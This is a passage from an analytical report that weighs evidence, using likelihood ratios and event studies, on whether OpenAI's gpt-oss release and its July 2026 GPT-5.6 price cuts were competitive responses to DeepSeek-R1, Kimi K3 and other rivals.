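Unlike R1's open release, gpt-oss needs a special explanation, because DeepSeek routinely published weights and OpenAI had long kept its language models closed. The evidence on whether R1 influenced OpenAI is different for the decision to release an open-weight model, the timing of the release, and the choice of what to release.

### Would OpenAI have published anyway?

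The claim about the decision is that without R1 and the Chinese open-weight models that followed it, OpenAI would not have released open weights by August 2025. The claim is false if OpenAI would have released any open-weight language model by then anyway, even one much weaker than gpt-oss.

The table gives likelihood ratios for four pieces of evidence and combines them for an observer who starts with even odds.

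| Evidence | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days between R1 and gpt-oss | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Project still at an early stage in April 2025 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Altman's admission in August 2025 | 3 | 10 |
| All four multiplied | 2.25 | 20 |
| Probability, starting from even odds | 69% | 95% |

The 197 days between the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss are not evidence for or against gpt-oss being a response (a likelihood ratio of 1), because some rival would almost certainly have released an open-weight model in that period anyway.

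The old plans are harder to weigh. A company that was going to publish anyway is more likely to have made such plans, perhaps twice as likely, which gives a ratio of 0.5. But OpenAI didn't carry out its plans for more than two years, as we would expect if it needed outside pressure. If these considerations cancel out, the ratio is 1.

In late April 2025 the project was still in its early stages, according to TechCrunch's sources. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's first open model in five years is coming*, adds that OpenAI was building the model from scratch rather than releasing an older one, as Kevin Weil had suggested in January it might. If Chinese models prompted the project, it would almost certainly have been at an early stage in April. If OpenAI would have released an open model by August regardless, the project might well have started in 2024, and the chance that it was still at an early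 stage in April falls to between a half and two-thirds. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 1.5 and 2 in favor of Chinese models having prompted the project.

The last ratio has the most influence on the result. Altman told reporters at a dinner, which *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025) dates to 14 August, that the prospect of a world built on Chinese open models had "loomed large" in the decision. A ratio of 10 is hard to defend, because he was describing what would have happened to the world without gpt-oss, not what OpenAI would have done without the Chinese models. He could sincerely have called those models a large factor even if OpenAI would have released gpt-oss anyway.

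Altman's remark was also closer to OpenAI's official line than its launch briefing suggests. On the day of the launch, OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a statement aimed at governments, argued that powerful open-weight models would encourage countries to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". Altman made much the same argument more bluntly nine days later.

Even a likelihood ratio of 3 may be too high. It rests on the earlier guess that the remark was 60 per cent likely if Chinese models influenced the decision and 20 per cent likely if they did not. But Chinese models may still have had some influence even if the claim is false. If there is an even chance that they did, the remark is 40 per cent likely when the claim is false, and the ratio falls to 1.5. With the lowest values for the other evidence, the final probability is only 53 per cent.

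These ratios are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose others. Multiplying them also requires judging each one given the evidence already counted. For example, OpenAI's failure to carry out its old plans already makes an early stage in April more likely, so someone who has allowed for that failure should use 1.5 rather than 2 for the April evidence.

The starting probability matters too. A sceptic who thinks that companies mostly follow their own plans might start at 20 per cent, and the ratios in the table would raise that to between 36 and 83 per cent. Starting at 10 per cent gives a range of 20 to 69 per cent. A sufficiently sceptical observer can therefore accept all of this evidence and still think that OpenAI would probably have published anyway.

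Altman's remark should be counted only once, although many outlets reported it and he said similar things on other occasions. Treating three such statements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would give a combined ratio of 27. But whatever led Altman to make the first statement, whether an accurate memory or a wish to please Washington, would probably lead him to repeat it. Once an observer knows about the first statement, a second is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is close to 1. A separate account from someone else involved in the decision would add more evidence, especially if given under oath.

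### How much of this is due to R1?

Most of the Chinese models were released too late to have caused the decision OpenAI announced on 31 March. Qwen3 appeared four weeks after the announcement, and Kimi K2, which NDTV names as an influence, appeared 102 days after it. Of the Chinese releases counted earlier, only R1 and the March version of DeepSeek's V3 were released early enough. If Chinese open-weight models led OpenAI to commit to releasing its own, R1 was probably the main influence.

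That doesn't mean that OpenAI would have published no weights without R1, because a later model could have prompted it to. OpenAI announced its plan 70 days after R1 came out and published gpt-oss 127 days after that. If Qwen3 had been the trigger instead, and each step had taken just as long, OpenAI would have published on 11 November 2025. In that case, OpenAI would have published no weights by August without R1, but it would still have published some in 2025.

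Suppose that, if the claim about the whole series is true, there is a two-in-three chance that no other Chinese model could have replaced R1 in time for August. The series' range of 69 to 95 per cent then becomes 46 to 63 per cent for R1 alone. The two-in-three figure is another guess, but any reasonable value makes the claim about R1 much less certain than the claim about the series.

Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argues that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI towards openness in ways that Llama could not. Meta had indeed been releasing Llama models for almost two years before R1 without OpenAI responding with an open-weight model. But R1 differed from the Llama models in several ways, including its reasoning ability, low price and fame, so the comparison can't show that OpenAI was reacting to R1's openness in particular.

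### The delays of June and July 2025

If R1 led OpenAI to start the project, it also determined roughly when gpt-oss could appear. R1 could also have made OpenAI hurry. In late April, *OpenAI Aims for Best-in-Class Status with New 'Open' AI Model* (Singh, 2025) reported that the company expected to launch in early summer. OpenAI was aiming for the end of June, about ten weeks after sources had described the model as barely begun. That schedule suggests urgency, although it could also reflect confidence from reusing methods from OpenAI's o-series reasoning models.

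OpenAI missed its launch target. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that Altman moved the launch to later in the summer, saying the research team had made unexpected progress that needed more time. He promised the result would be worth the wait.

By 10 July, The Verge had reported that OpenAI would publish a model about as capable as its o3-mini the following week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). On Friday 11 July, Altman confirmed that this had been the plan but delayed the release without giving a new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the project, called the model "phenomenal" but said that OpenAI had to set a high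 standard for something it could never retire.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on the same day. A few hours later, a commenter in *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (martinald, 2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wondered whether this was a coincidence. The commenter thought OpenAI could not risk releasing a middling open-weight model. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open models, but did not mention K2 in connection with it.

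OpenAI announced the delay on the day K2 was released, which is some evidence that K2 caused it. Eight notable open-weight releases besides R1 came out in the 197 days before gpt-oss, so the chance of one on any particular day is about 4 per cent. Observers could have noticed a release on the day of either delay announcement, which raises the chance of a coincidence to about 8 per cent. If K2 was the cause, OpenAI had to announce the delay before the launch planned for the following week, and the chance of its doing so on the day of K2's release might be one in four. The likelihood ratio is then about 3, which would raise an initial probability of 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

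But OpenAI apparently did not improve gpt-oss during the delay, as it probably would have if it had been trying to catch up with K2. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint that already existed when K2 came out, and they describe its abilities as similar to those of the released model. The 25 days between the delay and the launch were long enough for some improvement, since Olmo 3's developers improved their model with 21 more days of training.

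The Verge's description of an o3-mini-level model doesn't establish that gpt-oss improved during the delay. The larger released model nearly matches the stronger o4-mini, but the smaller one performs much like o3-mini, and The Verge's source may have been describing that one.

OpenAI also had good reason to be careful about safety that week. On 17 July it published a safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology under its own risk rules. Wallace and colleagues write that this made testing gpt-oss's biological knowledge especially important. Three groups of outside experts had also recommended changes to the tests, and OpenAI says it made many of those changes. The public record supports OpenAI's stated reason, safety, better than it supports the suggestion about K2, although a company embarrassed by a rival might also cite safety rather than admit that its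 model is not good enough.

The suggestion about K2 also shows how easily a theory of competitive response can fit any date. Observers could explain OpenAI's late launch after K2 as an effort to improve its model, but they could have explained an early launch as a rush to compete. One could likewise attribute the June delay to the updated version of R1, which had come out at the end of May. A claim about timing is testable only if it specifies in advance whether the rival's release should speed up or delay the later one.

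If K2 affected the release at all, it may have made approval easier, because OpenAI compared the biological risk of gpt-oss with that of existing open models, and a new model adds less danger when the existing ones are more capable. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* argues more broadly that Meta and Chinese developers had shown OpenAI that it could publish weights without great risk.

A release that goes ahead because rivals have already published similar models meets the definition of a competitive response, even if the developer doesn't want to compete. Such releases can also spread openness from one developer to the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise the danger step by step, with each adding little to what was already available. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

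gpt-oss finally appeared on 5 August, five weeks after the end-of-June target. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, as Gordon notes. This suggests that OpenAI's own calendar influenced the final date, since giving away a model close to o4-mini costs less in lost sales when a better paid model is about to arrive. OpenAI may also simply have finished its safety tests at about that time. Nothing in the public record shows a rival's release bringing the launch forward.

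### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI had still not decided what kind of model to release when Altman polled his followers on X on 18 February. He asked whether they preferred a small model about as capable as o3-mini, which would still need a GPU, or the best possible model for a phone. The Decoder reported that the o3-mini option was ahead with about 12 hours left.

The finished models perform at about the level of o3-mini and o4-mini, which is close to that option, and each can run on one GPU. Altman had described the choice in terms of OpenAI's own models and the hardware people owned. He did not offer a model of R1's size, which would have been far too large for either option. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would need nine 80-gigabyte GPUs.

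Both gpt-oss models use a sparse architecture called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network are split into many subnetworks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts in each layer and uses four per token. The model must hold all its parameters in memory but uses only a small share of them for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share an architecture, also use a mixture of experts.

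| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Qwen3, smaller sparse version | 30 billion | 3 billion | 10% |

The larger gpt-oss model is about as sparse as R1. Interconnects describes recent leading open models as very sparse designs inspired by DeepSeek's architecture and says gpt-oss fits the trend. DeepSeek may therefore have influenced the design of gpt-oss by publishing a successful example. But OpenAI could have learned from DeepSeek's published methods while working on a project it had started for other reasons.

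OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its secrets. Goldman reports that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components so that the release would not reveal how the best of its paid models worked. Some of those components were OpenAI's own, including an attention pattern similar to the one in GPT-3.

Interconnected sees R1's influence in three other features: the permissive licence, the visible reasoning and the publication of tools along with the weights. The last two are weak evidence because they follow from publishing a reasoning model's weights, whatever the motive. Anyone who runs a reasoning model on their own computer can read what it writes before answering, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden the reasoning of an open-weight model. OpenAI even advises developers not to show that text directly to their users. The main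 tool that Interconnected mentions is the tokenizer, which people need to run the model.

OpenAI had more freedom in choosing the licence, and the clearest sign of a rival's influence on that choice involves Meta. In March, Altman had promised not to copy the limit of 700 million monthly users in Llama's licence. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users, and Goldman describes Meta's limit as a way to stop companies like OpenAI from building on Llama.

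OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, which has no such limit. Alibaba used the same licence for Qwen3, and the French company Mistral had used it for years, whereas DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1. OpenAI also gave a reason that didn't depend on any particular rival, telling reporters that a permissive licence was developers' most common request, according to VentureBeat.

Other features suggest that OpenAI designed gpt-oss with its own products in mind. Like the o-series models that OpenAI sells, gpt-oss lets developers choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort. It is compatible with the interface developers use for OpenAI's paid models. It handles only text, and OpenAI directs anyone who wants to work with images to its paid service. Gülen reports that OpenAI also considered letting the open model pass difficult questions to its paid models. These choices would make sense if OpenAI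 wanted its free models to lead customers to its paid ones.

The models' ability is the best evidence in their design that OpenAI was responding to competitors. If OpenAI had only wanted to complete its product range, it could have released something clearly worse than the models it sold. Instead, it gave away a near match for o4-mini, which it was selling at $4.40 per million output tokens. Interconnects estimates that gpt-oss would cost at least ten times less to run. OpenAI had little reason to undercut itself so heavily unless a weaker model would have lost to other open ones.

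In April, Gülen reported that early tests suggested the model would surpass R1, so OpenAI or its testers were comparing it with R1. But R1 was one of several strong open models that gpt-oss had to compete with. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which Interconnected cites, later ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most capable American open-weight model but placed it behind R1 and a large version of Qwen3.

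### The case against a response

A sceptic can explain most of these facts without R1. OpenAI had been interested in publishing an open-weight model since 2022, and by 2025 it could make a good one cheaply by reusing its existing methods. Customers wanted models they could run themselves. In March, before it announced the project, OpenAI argued in a submission to the White House that America needed both open and closed models. It designed gpt-oss around its own products, postponed it twice for its own reasons and launched it two days before GPT-5. On this view, Altman's remark in August was a convenient story for a government that had just called for more American open models.

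Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a commercial reason that fits this account. In *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta* (Albergotti, 2025), he predicts that customers will want one provider for everything instead of combining several, and says the open models will help OpenAI's existing business.

This case explains why OpenAI would want to publish an open-weight model at some point, but not why it committed to one in March 2025. Altman had said only 59 days before the announcement, in the Reddit reply that Willison quotes, that open weights were not the company's top priority. OpenAI's interest in open weights and its customers' wish for local models both long predated that reply.

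The commercial argument also depends on competitors. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI told reporters most customers of its paid service were also using other companies' open models, but declined to say which. Taboga compares OpenAI's strategy with that of established software companies in the 1990s, which reacted to the spread of free software by supplying some themselves and earning money from related products and services. An open model could therefore complement OpenAI's paid ones and still be a response to rivals.

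This reply is much stronger for open-weight rivals in general than for R1. VentureBeat lists a small model from Qwen2.5, a series Alibaba released in September 2024, among the most downloaded on Hugging Face in August 2025. Mistral's and Meta's models were also popular before R1. OpenAI would have been losing some business to open models in early 2025 even if DeepSeek had never published R1. R1 explains the sudden change in OpenAI's priorities between January and March better than those older models do, but the completion of GPT-4.5 in February could explain it too.

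## Were the price cuts of July 2026 a response to Kimi K3?

OpenAI needed months to build gpt-oss, but it can change a price in a day. A price cut can therefore follow its trigger closely, with few other events in between. OpenAI cut the prices of two models on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. K3 may have affected the date, but OpenAI made the larger cut to a model that hardly competed with K3.

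### The sequence of events

Moonshot promised on K3's launch page (Kimi, 2026) to publish the model's weights by 27 July. The page includes test scores "current as of July 16", and *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) also dates the launch to 16 July, although some reports give the 17th. Moonshot met this deadline. Willison (2026) linked to the weights on 27 July in *27th July 2026*, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirms the date.

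OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has three models, Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna (the cheapest). OpenAI announced their prices on 26 June, in a statement that Willison quotes, and made the models generally available about two weeks later. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the July cuts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August cut to Sol as a promotion lasting at least three months.

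| Model | Price on 26 June | From 30 July | From 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

In each pair of prices, the first is per million input tokens and the second per million output tokens. K3 cost $3 and $15 at launch.

The cuts came only 14 days after K3's launch, while gpt-oss came 197 days after R1. A major closed model is released every 14.5 days on average, so about one would be expected in 14 days and about 14 in 197 days. Prices are also easier to compare than models, because an observer can check whether OpenAI cut the price of the model that competed with K3 and whether the cut was large enough to matter.

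With such a short lead time, almost any event in the preceding weeks passes the hoop test. Alibaba previewed a large open-weight model on 19 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Even the publication of K3's weights on 27 July came early enough for OpenAI to change a price. But OpenAI's announcement included a customer's endorsement and came a day after a long technical article, so OpenAI had probably been preparing it for more than three days.

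OpenAI also lowered its prices often that summer. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, after the cuts of July and August, the company launched GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna on 22 September at half the price of their predecessors or less. OpenAI therefore made three reductions in the 88 days from 26 June. If they came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the 14 days after K3's launch would be 38 per cent. If K3 was the trigger, a 70 per cent chance of a cut that soon seems reasonable, so the timing gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of a response to K3. The ratio would be higher if the later reductions were also responses to K3, because the rate of unrelated cuts would then be lower.

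### Plans and savings from before K3

OpenAI was discussing price cuts five weeks before K3. On 10 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to Christy's *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (2026). Sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI expected Anthropic to cut its prices and might do the same, but had not made a decision (*OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic*, 2026). Altman had also acknowledged that business customers were pressing for lower prices, according to Quartz (2026).

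These discussions had not led to a general price cut by 26 June. ndurner (2026) notes in *GPT 5.6 release* that Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5 and that Luna cost more than GPT-5.4 Mini, an earlier small model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas these came after three weeks. The earlier discussions therefore explain why OpenAI was willing to cut prices, but something after late June probably prompted it to act.

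A fall in OpenAI's own costs could explain the cuts. The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers had told colleagues in June about a way to more than halve the cost of inference (running a trained model). Its broadcast about that article, *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026), is dated 30 June, so the savings came before K3. The report relies on one anonymous source. It describes a test on ChatGPT traffic from logged-out users, which OpenAI could at one point serve with only a couple of hundred GPUs. OpenAI limits logged-out use, so the test doesn't show that the company could save as much on Luna or Terra.

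OpenAI gave more detail the day before the cuts, in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Better kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. Improvements to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the cost falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 per cent of its old level.

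A 30 per cent saving is far too small to offset an 80 per cent price cut. To keep the same ratio of price to cost on Luna, OpenAI would have needed other improvements that cut the remaining cost by 71 per cent. Better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across chips, may have provided some of this. OpenAI says it "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no figure. If the halving reported in June was a separate gain, the combined saving would be at least 65 per cent, but the June report and the July article may describe some of the same work.

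OpenAI could also have accepted a lower profit margin on Luna. Cheaper inference made large price cuts affordable, but OpenAI could have kept the savings as profit, so competition may still have determined how much of the savings OpenAI passed on to customers.

Altman's public comments point to Anthropic more than to Moonshot. *OpenAI降价75%，奥特曼称是被DeepSeek逼的？*, a 17 July article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports a recent post in which he said that Sol already cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI would happily cut prices by 75 per cent. The article doesn't date the post, so Altman may have written it just before or just after K3's launch. The article attributes his offer to pressure from DeepSeek, but the comparison it reports is with Anthropic. That comparison was also about Sol, whose price OpenAI did not cut on 30 July.

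### What each explanation predicts

The size of each cut is better evidence than its date. If OpenAI was responding to a particular rival, we would expect it to have cut the prices of the models that competed with that rival.

| Explanation | Cuts one would expect | Match with 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| K3 threatened to take customers | Mainly Sol and Terra | Terra only |
| OpenAI's models became cheaper to run | Similar percentages for all three | Poor, unless the savings differed greatly |
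| Anthropic offered more for the same price | Mainly Sol | Poor |
| Much cheaper models were taking routine work | Mainly Luna | Good |
| OpenAI had set Luna's first price too high | Luna, soon after launch | Good, but leaves Terra unexplained |

Moonshot presented K3 as a rival to the strongest models, saying that it trailed only Fable 5 and Sol overall. Sol cost twice as much as K3 for output, so it was the most exposed to competition on price, but OpenAI left its price unchanged for another three weeks. Luna already cost 60 per cent less than K3 for output, and it became 92 per cent cheaper. That cut mattered little to customers who were considering K3 for difficult work.

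Terra's price cut looks more like a response to K3. Terra's output price was the same as K3's before the cut and 20 per cent lower afterwards. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis considered comparable to K3. But OpenAI also reported a 20 per cent saving from its kernels, so the cut fits the cost explanation equally well.

Luna's relevant competitors were much cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens, by TMTPost's figures, so Luna cost 21 times as much at launch and about four times as much after the cut. DeepSeek had also permanently cut the price of its larger V4-Pro by 75 per cent in May. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, cost $4.40 in Taboga's comparison, less than Luna's original $6. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Taboga describes as unusually fast and efficient for its ability, added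 to the competition after K3's launch.

DeepSeek's prices were already low when OpenAI set Luna's at $1 and $6, so they do not explain why OpenAI cut Luna's price within five weeks. OpenAI may have set the price too high. Its page for software developers, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, says the model roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier families, yet Luna launched at a higher price than the larger Mini. If the price was too high, disappointing sales in the first weeks would have led OpenAI to cut it quickly, but OpenAI has not published sales figures that could confirm this.

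OpenAI may also have wanted customers to use its models together. It recommended that programmers plan a task with Sol and carry it out with Luna, which is more attractive when Luna is very cheap. TMTPost's *OpenAI 不靠最贵的模型卖钱了* interprets the cuts as an attempt to earn money from heavy use of cheap models instead of high prices for the best one. This would explain why OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged and offered a faster version at twice the price.

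TMTPost also reports that Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July at $5 and $25, half the price of Fable 5, and promoted it as almost as capable. Anthropic was offering a better model at the same price as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If OpenAI was following the plan that Bloomberg described, Opus 5 was a more likely trigger than K3. But Opus 5 competed with Sol, so it does not explain the Luna cut either.

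Sol's price in August shows how easily a price can seem to be based on a rival's. At $4 for input and $20 for output, Sol cost exactly a third more than K3 and a fifth less than Opus 5 on both. These ratios arise because all three companies charged round numbers and five times as much for output as for input, so they need not be a sign of deliberate positioning. The delay is more informative, since OpenAI could have cut Sol's price the day after K3's launch but waited 36 days.

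Suppose there was a 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would make its largest cut to Luna and leave Sol unchanged if K3 prompted the July cuts, and a 45 per cent chance if something else did. The likelihood ratio is then one-third. Multiplying it by the 1.8 for timing gives 0.6, which lowers a starting probability of 50 per cent to 38 per cent. Someone who thinks OpenAI's discussions and savings made a summer price cut likely anyway might start at 25 per cent and end at 17 per cent. These figures are guesses, but the timing would have to be much stronger evidence to outweigh the choice of models.

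The case that OpenAI was responding to Chinese models in general is stronger. Axios reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The Decoder makes a similar connection in its headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. In *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, Constellation Research expects open models from China and the United States to push prices down. These are outsiders' interpretations, but they fit the large cut to Luna's price. OpenAI credited efficiency. The only competing model it named in the announcement was Fable 5, which it said Luna outperformed on a test of professional work at almost 99 per cent lower cost per task.

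### Did publishing the weights matter?

Even if K3 prompted the cuts, OpenAI may have been responding to the model itself rather than its open weights. Open weights usually put pressure on prices because many companies can host the same model and compete for customers. Taboga notes that this competition limited the price of R1 to roughly the cost of renting the chips to run it.

K3's weights had no such effect at first. On the day Moonshot published them, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 and $15. The licence may have discouraged competition. It requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Few customers could run K3 themselves, because the files take up 1.56 terabytes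 and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips.

K3 was also more expensive to use than its token prices suggest. Taboga reports that it used about 130 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Running the tests on K3 cost 29 per cent less than on Sol, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2.

The weights did also help with capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 20 July because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and other hosts could serve some of the customers it turned away. OpenAI might also have lowered its prices because it expected these hosts to undercut one another later. But if Moonshot had kept the weights private, OpenAI would have faced nearly the same K3 price on 30 July. The cuts are therefore very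 weak evidence that publishing weights changes what a company's rivals do.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Share prices can react even faster than a company's own prices, and commentators often cite them to show how seriously a new model threatened its rivals. Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return one would normally expect. They first choose an estimation window, such as the 120 trading days ending two weeks before the event, and use it to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

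abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the event. Researchers then compare this total with the share's ordinary daily variation to judge whether it could be due to chance.

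Taboga reports the total change in price over a short window around each release, including any market-wide movement, and does not calculate abnormal returns.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (developer of the GLM models) | no data | −35.1% |
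| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

Adjusting roughly for the market's movement makes the difference between the two episodes clearer. If Nvidia's β is 2 and its α is zero, a 1.5 per cent fall in the market would normally lower its shares by 3 per cent. On these assumptions, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14 per cent after R1 but only −1.6 per cent after K3. The adjustment is imperfect because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, so subtracting the market's fall also removes some of the effect being measured.

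Taboga suggests that investors saw R1 as evidence that AI would need fewer chips, and K3 as a new competitor for companies that sell similar models. After K3's release, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend heavily on their models, fell sharply, while those of the more diversified Alibaba and Tencent lost 1.3 per cent or less. But companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and the July window also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what the releases caused.

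The R1 window raises a further difficulty because Nvidia's shares did not fall until Monday 27 January, a week after DeepSeek published R1. The release day was a US market holiday, but four trading days passed between it and the fall. If investors had understood R1 at once, prices should have moved on Tuesday 21 January. Taboga's explanation is that investors reacted only after the first data on R1's popularity and the first outside analyses had circulated. This is plausible, since the V3 report gave DeepSeek's low training costs a month earlier and investors apparently paid little attention.

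Choosing the window after seeing when prices fell can make chance movements look significant. If each of five trading days carries a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23 per cent. Nvidia's fall was far too large to be explained this way, but the window cannot establish how much of it was due to R1, or whether investors cared about R1's openness, ability or reported cost.

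Björkegren uses the same window for all 47 releases, 15 trading days before and after each. The method estimates a general trend in bond yields and an average effect for each day in the window, and it adds the effects together where windows overlap. Yields on 30-year bonds ended 0.13 to 0.18 points below the trend after closed releases and 0.11 to 0.15 points above it after open ones, slightly larger movements than the 0.1 points in the simpler comparison. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear, but the rise after open releases is less certain. In the simpler comparison, random dates often produced a rise as large.

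The results for shares are weaker. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500 and several large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences could be due to chance. For the S&P 500, the difference almost disappears when Björkegren includes 2025. K3 came out too late to be in the sample.

Both papers measure what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. After R1 they apparently expected lower demand for Nvidia's chips. By Taboga's figures, however, the company's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026. Share prices also do not reveal a developer's motives. The 5 per cent fall in OpenAI's futures, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, suggests that some investors thought K3 would hurt the company. They could have thought so whether OpenAI cut Luna's price because of K3, because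 of DeepSeek or because its own costs had fallen, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Share prices could matter indirectly. OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, so its executives had reason to worry about anything that lowered its value and might have cut prices to reassure investors. Showing this would require a record of what the executives discussed between 16 and 30 July.
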